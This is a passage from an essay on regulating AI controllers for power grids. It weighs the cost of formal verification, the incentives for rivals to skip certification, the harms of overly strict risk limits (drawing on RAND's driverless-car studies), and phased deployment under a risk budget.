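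Grid controllers may benefit less, because each grid and each major change needs another proof. Proofs also get harder as systems grow, though Ammann expects AI to change this. Bursuc and colleagues offer some evidence that it can in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where they gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic checking, and 27 percent in Lean, which demands more detailed proofs. Newer models are much stronger, but success on short programs reveals little about the cost of certifying a controller for a national grid.

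Cheaper proofs might not remove the temptation to skip them. Suppose a controller costs £10 million to build and £10 million to verify, and AI reduces these costs to £1 million and £3 million. A rival who skips verification can now charge a quarter of the certified price, instead of half. This is a realistic possibility, because Ammann warns that verification hasn't kept pace with how fast AI writes software.

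Spreading the cost of verification over more systems doesn't reduce the cost of the precautions a proof requires. NESO's 200 megawatts of extra reserve cost £3.23 million a year, however little it costs to prove that they are enough. Competitors would therefore still gain by loosening δ.

### When the limit is too strict

A fixed tolerance can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across hundreds of scenarios, early release nearly always saved more lives in the long run, in some cases hundreds of thousands. The early cars prevented some deaths immediately and improved with experience on the road.

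The same can happen on a grid. Suppose a national blackout happens once in 100 years under human operators and would happen once in 200 years under a controller available now. If the regulator insists on no more than one in 1,000 years, and developers need 20 years to reach that, the country can expect 0.1 more blackouts over those 20 years than if it had used the available controller. Assuming, as before, 100 deaths and £5 billion of damage per blackout, the delay leads to an average of ten more deaths and £500 million more damage.

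This argument depends on knowing that the new system is safer. If the controller had a hidden fault that added more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, early release would do more harm than waiting. An earlier RAND study by Kalra and Susan Paddock found that even a fleet of cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Cars can cover that distance in a few years, but comparable evidence for a single grid would take centuries to collect. The case for early release is therefore much stronger when accidents are common and small than when they are rare and catastrophic.

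Strict rules can also push people towards less safe alternatives. Bowman argues that excessive capital requirements drove lending out of banks and into less regulated firms. Similarly, if no controller could get a certificate, grid staff might follow the advice of an uncertified AI, with a human still officially in charge.

A regulator could avoid some of this harm by letting a promising controller run a small part of the grid under a small risk budget, and expanding its role as evidence accumulated. It could also publish in advance when δ would tighten and by how much, so that developers couldn't renegotiate at each deadline. The Basel Committee published such a timetable in 2017, but governments have been postponing it since.
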